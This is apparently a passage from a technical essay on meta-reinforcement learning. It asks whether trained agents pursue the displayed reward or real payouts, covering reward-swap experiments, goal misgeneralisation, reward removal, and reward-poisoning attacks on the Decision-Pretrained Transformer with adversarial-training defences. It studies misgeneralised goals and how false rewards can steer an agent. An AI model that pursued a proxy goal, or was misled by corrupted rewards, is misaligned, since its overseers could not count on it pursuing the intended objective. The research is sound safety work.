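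Kirsch and colleagues trained each architecture three times and ran 100 tests. With the rewards unchanged, the MetaRNN went directly to the hearts in every episode, while SymLA's reward began near zero and rose as it learned which object to collect. They then swapped the values, so that traps gave a reward of 1 and hearts gave −1. The MetaRNN kept collecting hearts, and its reward became negative. SymLA learned to collect traps, and its reward again rose over the lifetime.

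One number is enough to score this experiment in Hubinger's terms. The swap reverses the sign of every reward, so an agent's total under the new values is exactly minus its total under the old ones:

$$R_{\text{new}} = -R_{\text{old}}$$

A clearly negative total means the agent still optimises the old reward, a clearly positive total means it follows the new one, and a total near zero means it does neither. The MetaRNN fits the prediction for pure internalisation, specifically the version in which the agent stays competent. SymLA eventually fits the prediction for a pure modeller.

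SymLA's result is largely due to its design. Kirsch and colleagues point out that swapping the rewards is equivalent to swapping the heart and trap channels, and that the architecture treats its inputs alike whatever their order. For SymLA, the swapped task is the original task with the labels exchanged, so if it can learn one it can learn the other. The MetaRNN's result is more surprising. It received the displayed reward at every step, and networks of the same type learn bandit tasks from rewards, but its behavior did not adapt to a lifetime of negative rewards.

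In Hubinger's proposal only the displayed reward changes, whereas Kirsch and colleagues changed the scored reward along with it. As with the filtered bandit, the agent can't detect this difference and would behave in the same way in both cases. But the verdict on its behaviour would be the opposite:

| Agent | What it collects after the swap | If hearts really pay −1 now | If only the display is reversed |
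|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRNN | Hearts | Fails, with a score of −1 per item | Succeeds, with a score of 1 per item |
| SymLA, once it has learned | Traps | Succeeds, with a score of 1 per item | Fails, with a score of −1 per item |

So an engineer worried about a faulty or hacked reward display would regard the insensitivity that Kirsch and colleagues treat as overfitting as robustness. Neither agent can both follow real changes in reward and ignore false ones here, because nothing in its input indicates whether the display is accurate.

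The gridworld MetaRNN has a standing goal in the behavioural sense, because it keeps pursuing hearts when the displayed reward no longer favours them. It also does more than repeat a memorised route, since it has to find the heart from a new starting point in every episode. But Kenton and colleagues would expect an agent to change its policy when its actions have new effects. When Kirsch and colleagues shuffled the observations and actions in three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, SymLA coped but MetaRNNs trained on the unshuffled versions failed. The gridworld MetaRNN may therefore contain little more than a fixed mapping from object positions to moves.

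### Following a partner into losses

In the other experiment, the reward rules stayed the same and only the agent's partner changed. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained an agent at DeepMind to learn from a demonstrator within a single episode (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2023 as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*.

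The agent must visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D landscape in a cyclic order that differs from task to task. The first sphere always gives a reward of 1. After that, the correct next sphere gives 1 and an incorrect one gives −1, and the agent then continues as if the wrong sphere had been its first. Going round the cycle in either direction counts as correct. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right with probability $2/4! = 1/12$, so having an expert to copy helps. In training, a scripted expert who knows the order accompanies the agent but disappears at random, which forces the agent to remember the route.

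This case is relevant only because the agent could see its rewards. Bhoopchand and colleagues write that it "observes its own reward", in a set-up inspired by RL². Rohin Shah and colleagues, who studied the same agent in *Goal Misgeneralization*, confirm that its observations included past reward.

The agent copied experts faithfully. In 1,000 trials, every complete correct cycle it made went in the direction the expert had shown. It copied bad demonstrators just as faithfully. When the bot switched to a wrong route halfway through an episode, the agent followed it. When the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, the agent continued on the wrong route alone.

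Shah and colleagues tested the agent with an "anti-expert" partner that stays for the whole episode and visits the spheres in the worst possible order. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, E, a partner that repeats A, C, E, B, D never moves to a neighbouring sphere in the cycle, so an agent that copies it gets 1 for the first sphere and −1 for every sphere after that. Its total after ten visits is −8. An agent that learned from its rewards would follow the partner to the second sphere, receive −1 and start trying other orders. The trained agent kept following the partner and scored far worse than a random policy.

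Nobody tampered with the display, so the displayed reward matched the real payout throughout. The agent would have had reason to abandon the partner whether it pursued the displayed reward for its own sake or used it as evidence of payouts. It stayed with the partner, which suggests a standing goal. Shah and colleagues describe that goal as imitating the demonstration. They use "goal" for any task that the behaviour can be seen as solving, and make no claim about what the network represents.

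The agent may have been unable to find the right order by itself, since it couldn't solve the task when Bhoopchand and colleagues left the bot out entirely. Even so, an agent whose behaviour depended much on its rewards should at least have stopped, because doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1 instead of a growing loss. Bhoopchand and colleagues also found a neuron in the network that was active whenever the agent was in a sphere, regardless of the reward it received there. This fits an agent that tracks its visits more closely than its rewards, although a single neuron is weak evidence about the whole network.

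The design doesn't prevent the agent from using its rewards. In an earlier experiment, Bhoopchand and colleagues trained it on one simple kind of task, with four spheres on flat ground and no obstacles. They tracked how much it depended on the expert with a measure they call cultural transmission:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

$E$ is the expert's score, and the three $A$ terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present for the full episode, absent, or present for the first half only. The measure is about 0 for an agent that ignores the expert, about 0.75 for one that only follows, and about 1 for one that follows and then remembers. During training it rose to 0.75 and then to nearly 1, as the agent learned to follow and then remember. Later it fell towards 0 while the agent's score continued to rise. By then the agent was trying out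 orders itself, working out which was correct, and running it more efficiently than the expert.

The agent that followed bad partners was trained on a harder curriculum. Whenever the measure rose above a threshold, an automatic procedure enlarged the worlds, added obstacles and changed the bot's speed and dropout, which kept the measure between about 0.75 and 0.85. Copying therefore remained worthwhile throughout training. Bhoopchand and colleagues hypothesize that the agent followed bad partners because the expert in training was always nearly perfect. They suggest that training with noisy experts, and with experts whose objectives differ from the agent's, could teach it whom to copy and when to explore alone.

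### Why constant rewards favour a standing goal

In both experiments, outer training held constant the fact that the experimenters later changed. Hearts always gave reward, and the partner was always right. Kirsch and colleagues illustrate the effect with two-armed bandits in which the first arm usually gives far more reward. A MetaRNN trained on them learns to favour the first arm immediately, whatever rewards it observes. This policy is the best one for those bandits, but it does very badly when the second arm gives more reward.

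A small calculation shows how much reward-following raises average reward in outer training. Suppose an agent collects 50 items per lifetime, and hearts and traps swap values in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of lifetimes. An agent that always collects hearts averages $50(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. An agent that starts with hearts but switches to traps after one reward of −1 loses only 2 points in each swapped lifetime, so it averages $50 - 2\varepsilon$. An agent that starts with no preference guesses on the first item, earning 0 on average, and gets the other 49 right, so it averages 49.

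| Lifetimes with swapped values | Always collects hearts | Starts with hearts, switches after a −1 | Starts with no preference | Gain from being ready to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 49 | 0 |
| 1% | 49 | 49.98 | 49 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 40 | 49.8 | 49 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

If the values never swap, being ready to switch earns no extra reward, and starting with no preference loses a point. Outer training therefore penalises an agent that learns about hearts from scratch, as SymLA does, but it rewards an agent that always collects hearts and one that would switch if it ever saw a −1 equally. Which of those two emerges depends on the architecture and the optimiser. The agent that always collects hearts seems easier to learn because it needs no memory, and the MetaRNN's behaviour suggests that outer training found this one. The same reasoning may explain why the RL²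 agent of Laskin and colleagues did badly once the even-numbered arms gave higher rewards.

At 1% the gain is only about 2% of the total, and an optimiser could easily miss it among the noise. However, the gain is concentrated in a few lifetimes where the heart collector has a regret of 100 points, meaning that it scores 100 points less than an agent that knows which item pays. A training method that looked for high-regret tasks would find these lifetimes quickly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) supports this idea in a related setting, where an adversary chooses training levels on which the agent has high regret. For all but one combination of method and environment, the adversary picked levels where the true goal and a proxy for it call for different behaviour more often than random sampling would have. In one environment, Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based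 method led to the true goal when only 1% of the underlying levels distinguished it from the proxy. In each environment, these methods worked at some proportions where training on randomly sampled levels produced the wrong goal.

Variety in training has to separate the intended goal from other goals that would earn the same reward. The cultural-transmission agent trained on a huge range of landscapes, but following the partner earned reward in all of them. Shah and colleagues found that a modest amount of relevant variety can be enough in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learns to run to the end of the level rather than to the coin. When training placed the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the agent went for it wherever it was in testing. In another of their gridworlds, agents collected shields to defend themselves from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which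 monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer of the apples that earned reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, generalised correctly.

Recent work on prediction tasks finds a similar shift from stored answers to learning in context. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that as the number of training tasks grows, transformers go from behaving like a predictor that has memorised those tasks to behaving like one that generalises, and that this holds across several settings. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates the number of tasks from how different they are. Its 480 models trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, spread over angles from 15 to 180 degrees. Both kinds of diversity mattered. With too little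 diversity, the models did only in-weights learning, relying on what training had stored in their weights instead of learning new tasks from the context. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical account in which diversity lets a model handle tasks that had zero probability in training, and supports it with experiments on models such as GPT-2.

These results are about prediction, with no displayed reward to reverse, so they bear only indirectly on reward-following. In reinforcement learning, *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* uses games so different that a fixed policy doesn't carry over, and the language model has to infer each game's structure as it plays. By the calculation above, such training should weaken standing goals tied to any particular game. It may also make later training less effective.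 *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) varied the number of layouts, object assignments and task structures while holding the training budget fixed. Greater diversity improved transfer but made agents worse at continuing to learn when training moved on to new sets of tasks. This drawback concerns further changes to the weights, so it matters to anyone who hopes to correct an agent by retraining it.

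Shah and colleagues note that training always leaves many features of the world fixed, and that it is hard to anticipate which will change later. The accuracy of the reward display is usually one of these fixed features. If training varied which object gave reward but always displayed the reward accurately, the agent would have no reason to learn to discount a false display.

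## Removing the reward from the context

Removing the reward seems like a natural way to test whether an agent seeks it, but researchers use the word "removal" for three different interventions. They can set every displayed reward to zero, mask the reward input so that the agent gets no value, or train a new agent without the input. These interventions can lead to different behaviour.

### A hidden cell in a room of 25

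Take a smaller version of Dark Room, with 25 cells in a 5-by-5 grid and a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends on the hidden goal cell. At the start, each cell has a 1 in 25 chance of being the goal. A zero rules out the cell where the agent is standing, so after zeros in $n$ different cells, each unvisited cell $c$ has probability

$$P(\text{goal} = c \mid n \text{ zeros}) = \frac{1}{25 - n}$$

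A well-trained agent will therefore keep moving to unvisited cells until it sees a 1, then stay there. If it reaches a new cell at every step, it finds the goal on the 13th cell on average and scores about 88 in a 100-step episode.

Suppose an experimenter sets every displayed reward to zero. When the agent steps onto the goal, it sees a 0, rules that cell out and walks on. After seeing zeros on 24 different cells, it should be certain that the goal is the remaining cell. After the 25th, its record contradicts every task in outer training, and Bayesian reasoning no longer predicts what it will do. A zero on the goal cell is a false report, so this kind of removal is a mild form of the corruption an attacker could use.

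A masked reward gives no evidence about any cell, so each still has a 1 in 25 chance. An agent that has learned what a missing value means has no reason to prefer one cell to another and may as well stand still. If outer training never included missing values, the input is unfamiliar, and the agent's behaviour depends on how its network happens to respond. If an engineer masks the reward by replacing it with 0, the agent cannot distinguish this from a real reward of zero unless a separate flag marks the value as missing.

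Training without the reward input produces a different agent. In this room, every policy that ignores reward has the same expected score. If the goal were in one particular corner half the time, the new agent would learn to go to that corner and stay there. Comparing its score with the original agent's would show how much the reward input improves performance, but not how the original agent would behave without it.

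The score alone doesn't show whether an agent is searching or standing still, because both average about 4 points per 100 steps. An agent that keeps sweeping the room spends about one step in 25 on the goal, and an agent that never moves starts on the goal in one task out of 25. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to look at where the agent goes.

The prediction of endless searching assumes that the agent's memory keeps track of the remaining cells. Alver and Precup cite an earlier finding that supports this assumption: giving an RL² agent the outputs of a separate belief-tracking network did not qualitatively change its final behaviour. But they also note reports that RL² does poorly when rewards are sparse, so an RL² agent that failed to search might simply be bad at searching. A better subject would be the agent in *METTA* (2026), which uses a long memory to explore when rewards are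 sparse. It covered more of its environment than the comparison agents did, with less overlap between episodes. Removing the reward would leave this agent with a record of zeros, which would look like a real search that hasn't succeeded yet.

### Zeroing a signal or training without it

The clearest measurements of how zeroing a signal differs from training without it use a signal other than the reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, extended Algorithm Distillation so that the agent also predicts its own future return and writes the prediction, a "value token", into its context at each step. After training, they zeroed the token or froze it at its first value, and left the real rewards in place. They also trained ordinary Algorithm Distillation, without the token, on the same data with a closely matched network. The table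 gives average returns on two gridworld tasks, crossing a walled area and getting past a blocked, locked door.

| Value token | Crossing task | Blocked-door task |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.942 | 0.936 |
| Frozen at its first value | 0.286 | 0.241 |
| Set to zero | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Never present (Algorithm Distillation) | 0.929 | 0.911 |

An agent trained without the token does almost as well as one that has it, but an agent trained with the token loses about nine tenths of its return when the token is set to zero. This is probably because the zero leads it to imitate a policy that has had little training. In training, the token showed the average return of the partly trained policy whose actions the transformer was copying, so low values accompanied the actions of the least trained policies.

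Therefore, if an agent's performance collapses when a quantity in its input is set to zero, that doesn't show that the agent was pursuing that quantity or that the task required it, even when the quantity is the reward.

### Recurrent agents and world models

Most removal results for recurrent agents come from tasks where no other input could replace the reward. Wang and colleagues used a two-step task in which the first choice leads to one of two states, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and any reward is delivered in the state reached. Without reward information, the network performed at chance, as it had on bandits. Its inputs still showed which state it had reached, but not whether it had been rewarded there.

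*MAMBA* (2024) reports a similarly sharp drop in return for an agent that learns a world model, a network that predicts how its environment will respond. In the Rooms-3 environment, the agent's return was 156.2 with the reward in its observations and 11.5 without it. This was expected, since the agent could not tell tasks apart without the reward.

The losses were less uniform in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which removed the previous reward from the input of a transformer world model. Performance fell clearly on a task where a simulated cheetah must run at an unknown target speed. It also fell noticeably in a sparse-reward version of that task, because the pattern of zero and non-zero rewards still carries information about the task. On a sparse navigation task, the loss was fairly small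 in offline testing, where the agent works from recorded data, but substantial when the agent had to adapt online. Perhaps the recorded behaviour contained some of the same information as the reward.

### A map without a destination

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, set a transformer's reward inputs to zero and examined the network's internals. They trained a three-layer version of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on 5-by-5 grids with one hidden reward. The transformer receives a random ten-number code for each cell instead of its coordinates, and the codes change from task to task. It is given a record of a random walk through the grid and must choose the best action from a given cell, so it has to infer from the record which codes belong to neighbouring cells.

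The model needed only one reward in its record to perform nearly as well as possible. When the record showed only a roundabout path to the reward, the model took the shortest route in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% expected by chance. This route often went through cells it had never seen.

Fang and Rajan found that the network's internal representations of the cells came to match the layout of the grid as the record grew. Setting every reward in a 250-step record to zero left this map largely unchanged. Their other analyses suggest that the network's second layer uses the map to compute the angle from the current cell to the goal, and that the agent moves in that direction. Without a reward in the record, the map has no goal on it, so the network has no angle to compute.

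They report no test of the prediction that the agent will search the grid endlessly after this change. Their records would not suit such a test, because they come from a fixed random walk rather than the agent's own search. A walk of 250 steps will usually visit nearly all 25 cells, so the zeroed record rules out almost every possible goal.

They did test behaviour in a second kind of task, a maze shaped like a binary tree, with 127 nodes in seven levels and the reward at one of the 64 leaves. At each node, the agent can stay, go up to the parent or go down to either child. Zeroing the rewards changed the match between map and maze more than it had in the grid, though plots of the representations still showed the branching structure. Across 50 mazes without reward information, the model went up to the parent by default, except at the root.

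This looks like a standing goal of reaching the root, but a calculation suggests a simpler explanation. If the agent knows nothing about where the reward is, a node $d$ levels below the root has a $2^{-d}$ chance of having the rewarded leaf beneath it. For nodes between the root and the leaves,

$$P(\text{up is best}) = 1 - 2^{-d}, \qquad P(\text{left is best}) = P(\text{right is best}) = 2^{-(d+1)}$$

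One level below the root, going up is best with probability 1/2, and moving to each child is best with probability 1/4. Further down, going up is even more likely to be best. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns the probability that each action is best, so outer training should teach it to go up by default when it lacks reward information. Fang and Rajan count only six nodes out of 127 where the best action is to go down, so an agent that always went up would choose correctly at about 95% of nodes. However, it would never reach the reward unless it started there.

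The calculation treats the rewards as missing. An agent that instead took each zero as ruling out a leaf would go down at nodes with most of the unvisited leaves beneath them. Such nodes would be rare, so the overall proportions of actions that Fang and Rajan report can't show which interpretation the model learned.

### Adapting without any reward

Some agents adapt well without reward because the task gives them other information. An early case comes from Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *NoRML*, who considered robots whose goal stays the same while their bodies or sensors change. Outer training produces a starting policy $\pi_\theta$ and a second network, $A_\psi$, which scores each move from the state before it, the action and the state after it. In a new task, the robot makes some attempts without rewards and then updates its weights once:

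$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \theta_{\text{offset}} + \alpha \sum_t A_t\, g_t$$

Here $A_t$ is the score that $A_\psi$ gives to the move at step $t$, and $g_t$ is the direction of weight change that makes that move's action more likely. $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and $\theta_{\text{offset}}$ is a learned shift that is the same for every task. An ordinary policy gradient update would use an estimate based on actual rewards in place of $A_\psi$. This method shows that outer training can store a goal that remains when the reward is removed, though it isn't in-context reinforcement learning because the weights change.

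In one experiment, a point had to move from (0, 0) to (1, 0) while all its moves were rotated by an unknown angle. $A_\psi$ never received the reward as an input, yet it learned to score moves toward (1, 0) highest. It learned similar scores when the only reward in outer training was −1 per step until arrival. In another experiment, the controls for a simulated cheetah's two hips were sometimes swapped. The policy adapted reasonably well after a single attempt, while MAML, a comparison method that uses real rewards, needed at least five. Yang and colleagues write that such an algorithm has to develop "its own internal notion of reward".

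The target never moved during outer training, so this case is the same as the hearts and traps. If somebody moved the target and its reward to (−1, 0), $A_\psi$ would presumably keep favouring moves toward (1, 0), because nothing in its input would indicate the change.

Ada and Ugur (2025), in *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the data this approach needs from 25 attempts to one. Their method infers from that attempt how the new environment behaves, then generates simulated attempts for the update. They also describe Rapid Motor Adaptation, which is closer to in-context learning. It estimates hidden features of the environment from a robot's recent states and actions, and adjusts the robot's behaviour within an episode.

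A designer can also replace the missing reward with an estimate. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) concerns agents that balance several kinds of reward and need the amount of each collected so far as an input. It suggests training a model to predict the rewards from recorded transitions, then giving the agent those predictions after deployment. If the real reward were disconnected, such an agent would still receive a reward signal, but the signal would be only as accurate as the model.

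Unsupervised meta-reinforcement learning uses the opposite arrangement, in which agents learn from interaction without rewards and first encounter rewards at test time. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with the standard kind. Any goal such an agent pursues at test time is more likely to come from the displayed reward than from its training, because no reward favoured one outcome over another while it was learning.

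### A learned reward inside the system

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) describes a system in which a recurrent network takes the history of a task as input and outputs an intrinsic reward, meaning one that comes from the system and not from the environment. A new policy then trains on the intrinsic reward alone for 4,000 steps, which is eight episodes of controlling a simulated robot arm. Outer training adjusts the recurrent network so that policies trained on its rewards perform well.

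Outer training scores each policy using detailed rewards for partial progress, but the recurrent network never receives those rewards as inputs. The only non-zero outside rewards it receives are a bonus when the arm first reaches the goal in an episode and a penalty of −0.2 at the end of a failed episode. A failed episode therefore contains one such reward in 500 steps, and the network's own evaluation has to guide the policy the rest of the time. When tasks differed only in the positions of objects and goals, policies trained this way succeeded more often than policies trained directly on hand-designed detailed rewards.

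Removing the intrinsic reward would leave the policy nothing to learn from. Removing the outside reward would have a less predictable effect, because the recurrent network would keep producing intrinsic rewards. A run of zeros is a normal part of searching in the hidden-cell room, but an episode of all zeros would fall outside this network's training, where every failure ended with −0.2. If the policy improved anyway, an experimenter might conclude that the system had learned without reward, when it had followed the intrinsic reward that was still in place.

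### Using the reward and wanting it

A drop in performance after the reward is removed is good evidence that an agent uses the displayed reward, but not that it wants the reward. In the hidden-cell room, an agent that pursues the displayed reward and one that pursues real payouts both search until they see a 1, so both do badly when the display is removed. The drop also doesn't show that the agent has no goal without reward, because it may still be looking for a goal cell that it can no longer recognise.

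An experimenter could try to tell the two agents apart by putting a lamp on the goal cell and telling the agent that the display is off. An agent that wants real payouts should still go to the lamp, while an agent that wants only displayed reward has no reason to. This works only if the agent understands the message. If outer training never included episodes with the display off, the agent's behaviour may just be a response to an unfamiliar input. If outer training did include them and scored real payouts, it rewarded going to the lamp and so selected against agents that want only the display. Language models may partly avoid this problem because they can learn from text what a missing score means. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) already tests zeroed and absent rewards as separate conditions.

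## Corrupting the reward: the Decision-Pretrained Transformer under attack

A false reward can mislead an agent, while a missing one only leaves it uninformed. Most earlier research on false rewards studied attacks during training, in which the attacker changes the resulting policy by corrupting the rewards used to train it. After training, false rewards can't affect a fixed policy, because it doesn't read them, but they can still mislead a meta-trained agent, which keeps learning from its rewards.

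In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) study reward poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting the rewards a learner receives. They examine how far false rewards can mislead the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and whether further training can prevent this.

### What the attacker can do

At each step the environment produces a real reward $r_t$. The agent sees a displayed reward $d_t$, which an attacker sometimes replaces:

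$$d_t = \begin{cases} r_t^{\dagger} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \\ r_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker knows the real reward and the agent's action when it picks the false value $r_t^{\dagger}$. The agent sees only $d_t$, and nothing marks which values are false. The agent is always scored on the real reward, $r_t$.

The attacker tries to keep the agent's real payouts low without changing the rewards too much. It maximises, in slightly simplified form,

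$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \lVert \mu^{\dagger} - \mu \rVert_2 - B\big)$$

Here $\mu$ contains the real average rewards, $\mu^{\dagger}$ contains the averages of the false ones, and $B$ is the attacker's budget. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is 10, so the attacker can exceed the budget but incurs a large penalty. A similar penalty limits the variance of the false rewards.

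In a bandit problem, the attacker adds a fixed number $\phi_i$ to the real reward of each arm $i$ on the corrupted steps. This moves the arm's average displayed reward by $\varepsilon\phi_i$. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $B = 3$, an attacker that uses its whole budget on one arm moves that arm's average by 1.2. The real averages all lie between 0 and 1, so this can make the best arm look like the worst.

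### Training against attackers

The defence adds a second phase to outer training:

1. Pretrain an ordinary DPT on clean records.
2. Draw 200 tasks and give each one its own attacker.
3. Run the agent in every task while the attackers corrupt its displayed rewards. Save one record with the displayed rewards for the agent and one with the real rewards for the attacker.
4. Update each attacker with REINFORCE, which makes attacks more likely if they led to low payouts.
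5. Train the agent to predict the action that is really best, given the corrupted record. As in pretraining, an oracle supplies the label.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for 20 rounds in the main bandit experiment.

The procedure is meant to reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. In the early rounds the agent's regret rises sharply as the attackers improve, then falls as the agent learns to recover. Sasnauskas and colleagues call the resulting agent AT-DPT, for adversarially trained DPT.

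### Results on the five-armed bandit

The test bandits follow the design of Lee and colleagues, with real averages drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each test lasts 500 pulls, with 40% of the rewards corrupted at a budget of 3. The table gives regret on the real payouts. In the last column, each algorithm faces an attacker trained against it. For AT-DPT, this attacker comes from a separate training run, so the agent has not encountered it.

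| Algorithm | Clean rewards | Random shifts | Attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| Corruption-robust UCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

The best of five such arms averages 5/6 and a random arm averages 1/2, so random choice would have an expected regret of $500 \times (5/6 - 1/2) \approx 167$. Even the attacked Thompson sampler does better than that, though the attack makes it choose much worse arms.

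The two algorithms designed to resist corruption did only slightly better than the ordinary ones, even though Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned both for this test. AT-DPT also remained effective against attackers trained against other algorithms, and its highest regret in the main comparison was 29.8. Training against random shifts helped much less than training against learned attackers.

A transformer trained with Algorithm Distillation to copy Thompson sampling had a regret of 84.5 under the attacker trained against DPT, compared with 97.8 for Thompson sampling itself. By learning to imitate Thompson sampling, the transformer had also acquired most of its weakness to the attack.

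### How an agent can discount false rewards

Imagine an arm A that really averages 0.8 and an arm B that really averages 0.3. The attacker splits its budget equally, lowering A and raising B on 40% of pulls. The resulting averages are:

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rewards | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| False rewards, budget 3 | −1.32 | 2.42 |
| All displayed rewards, budget 3 | −0.05 | 1.15 |
| False rewards, budget 1 | 0.09 | 1.01 |
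| All displayed rewards, budget 1 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

An agent that compares average displayed rewards picks B under either budget. At budget 3, though, the false rewards are easy to spot because they are about seven standard deviations from the true ones and far outside the range of averages that outer training produces. An agent that expected false rewards could ignore them and see that A gives more reward. At budget 1, the false rewards look like ordinary ones, and the agent needs many more pulls to tell which are true.

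Standard bandit algorithms compare averages. If rewards are normally distributed with known noise, the average and the number of pulls contain everything a Bayesian agent needs to know about an arm. Ordinary noise does little harm to this method, and Lee and colleagues found that DPT coped with noise levels not included in its training. A consistent shift in one direction does much more damage. Transformers trained to do linear regression in context have a related weakness. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) shows that changing a single example can hijack the predictions of a simple version, and attributes this to the learned algorithm's failure to identify and remove outliers.

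Sasnauskas and colleagues interpret AT-DPT as posterior sampling with a corrected posterior, meaning one that accounts for how the attacker corrupts the rewards. Given a record $h$ of actions $a_t$ and displayed rewards $d_t$, the probability of a task $\tau$ can be written as

$$P(\tau \mid h) \propto p(\tau) \prod_t \Big[(1-\varepsilon)\, p(d_t \mid a_t, \tau) + \varepsilon\, q(d_t \mid a_t, \tau)\Big]$$

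where $p(\tau)$ is how common the task was in outer training, $p(d_t \mid a_t, \tau)$ is the probability of an honest reward of that size, and $q$ is the probability that the attacker would display it. An agent that trusts every reward sets $\varepsilon$ to zero. It's the same kind of correction that makes an agent wait for 20 zeros instead of 4 when it knows that the display is often wrong.

This interpretation relies on an analogy with Lee and colleagues' theorem about ordinary DPT. The theorem's conclusion holds only approximately in practice. Sasnauskas and colleagues don't prove that their training reaches an equilibrium, and they add the condition that the real averages can still be identified from the corrupted rewards.

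Still, the results fit the interpretation well. When the budget was 1 in both training and testing, AT-DPT's regret was 29.3, barely lower than Thompson sampling's 30.1 and DPT's 31.6, each facing its own attacker. When the test budget rose to 3, Thompson sampling's regret tripled to 94.1, while the AT-DPT trained at budget 1 stayed about the same, at 28.5. An agent that separates true rewards from false ones should show this pattern, because larger corruptions are easier to detect.

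AT-DPT also seems to have learned how trained attackers behave. Its regret was 38.7 under random shifts and 24.2 with an attacker trained against it, whereas DPT did worse with the trained attacker. A trained attacker does more damage by lowering the best arm's rewards and raising the others', so suspiciously low rewards are a clue that an arm is good, which random shifts don't provide.

### Larger tasks and adaptive attackers

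The tampering may even have helped AT-DPT on linear bandits. These tasks have ten arms, and each arm's average reward combines a known structure shared by all tasks with two unknown numbers specific to the task. With clean rewards, AT-DPT had a regret of 3.89. When an attacker trained against it corrupted 20% of rewards, its regret fell to 1.37, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Sasnauskas and colleagues don't discuss this drop, but an agent that could use the attacker's pattern as a clue would produce it.

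The next table shows results with 40% of rewards corrupted by attackers trained against each agent.

| Task and measure | Agent | Clean rewards | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bandit, regret (lower is better) | DPT | 3.35 | 71.42 |
| | AT-DPT | 3.89 | 2.49 |
| Darkroom2, total reward (higher is better) | DPT | 306.8 | 143.5 |
| | AT-DPT | 267.4 | 242.2 |
| Miniworld, total reward (higher is better) | DPT | 110.0 | 70.2 |
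| | AT-DPT | 112.7 | 104.8 |

Darkroom2 is a 5-by-5 version of Dark Room with two hidden goals, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 2. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the attacker can raise or lower the reward by 1 in chosen places. Miniworld is a 3D room with four coloured boxes. The agent sees small images and has to find out which box gives reward.

When the rewards were uncorrupted, AT-DPT did worst relative to DPT in Darkroom2, where it earned 13% less. This is what we would expect from a cautious agent, since it has to allow for corruption even when there is none. In Miniworld, AT-DPT did not do measurably worse than DPT, though the confidence intervals there are wide.

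All these attackers follow a fixed rule for each action or place. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, transformers that use the record of the agent's behaviour to adjust their false rewards during the episode. Against an adaptive attacker on the five-armed bandit, the ordinary AT-DPT had a regret of 88.1, compared with 97.9 for the undefended DPT. Both figures have an uncertainty of around 20, so the defence may not have helped.

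Training against adaptive attackers reduced the regret to 37.1. Under a fixed-rule attacker, the resulting agent had a regret of 38.0, compared with 22.8 for the agent trained on such attackers. Its average regret on clean rewards rose to 21.3. The workshop paper *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation* applies a related idea, but adds adversarial variations of the training environments instead of false rewards.

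### Does the robust agent have a standing goal?

In the example with two arms and a budget of 3, the displayed rewards favour B on average, but an agent like AT-DPT should keep pulling A. This behaviour meets the definition of a standing goal.

However, AT-DPT differs from the gridworld agent that kept collecting hearts, whose target was fixed before the test began. AT-DPT has no preset target arm and must infer the best one from the displayed rewards. Its rule for using that evidence stays the same, which is to pick whichever arm probably gives the most reward.

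The agent persists in this way only against the kinds of false reward it has experienced. Under random shifts AT-DPT was no better than DPT, and an adaptive attacker removed most or all of its advantage. An agent that wanted real payouts but had a poor model of how the display might be false would fail in the same way, so these failures don't show that AT-DPT was pursuing the displayed reward.

The training is stronger evidence that displayed reward is not the agent's goal. An agent that pulled whichever arm displayed the most reward would often choose B when the label was A, so step 5 would train this habit away. On the attacks it trained with, AT-DPT is therefore better described as using the displayed reward as evidence of payouts.

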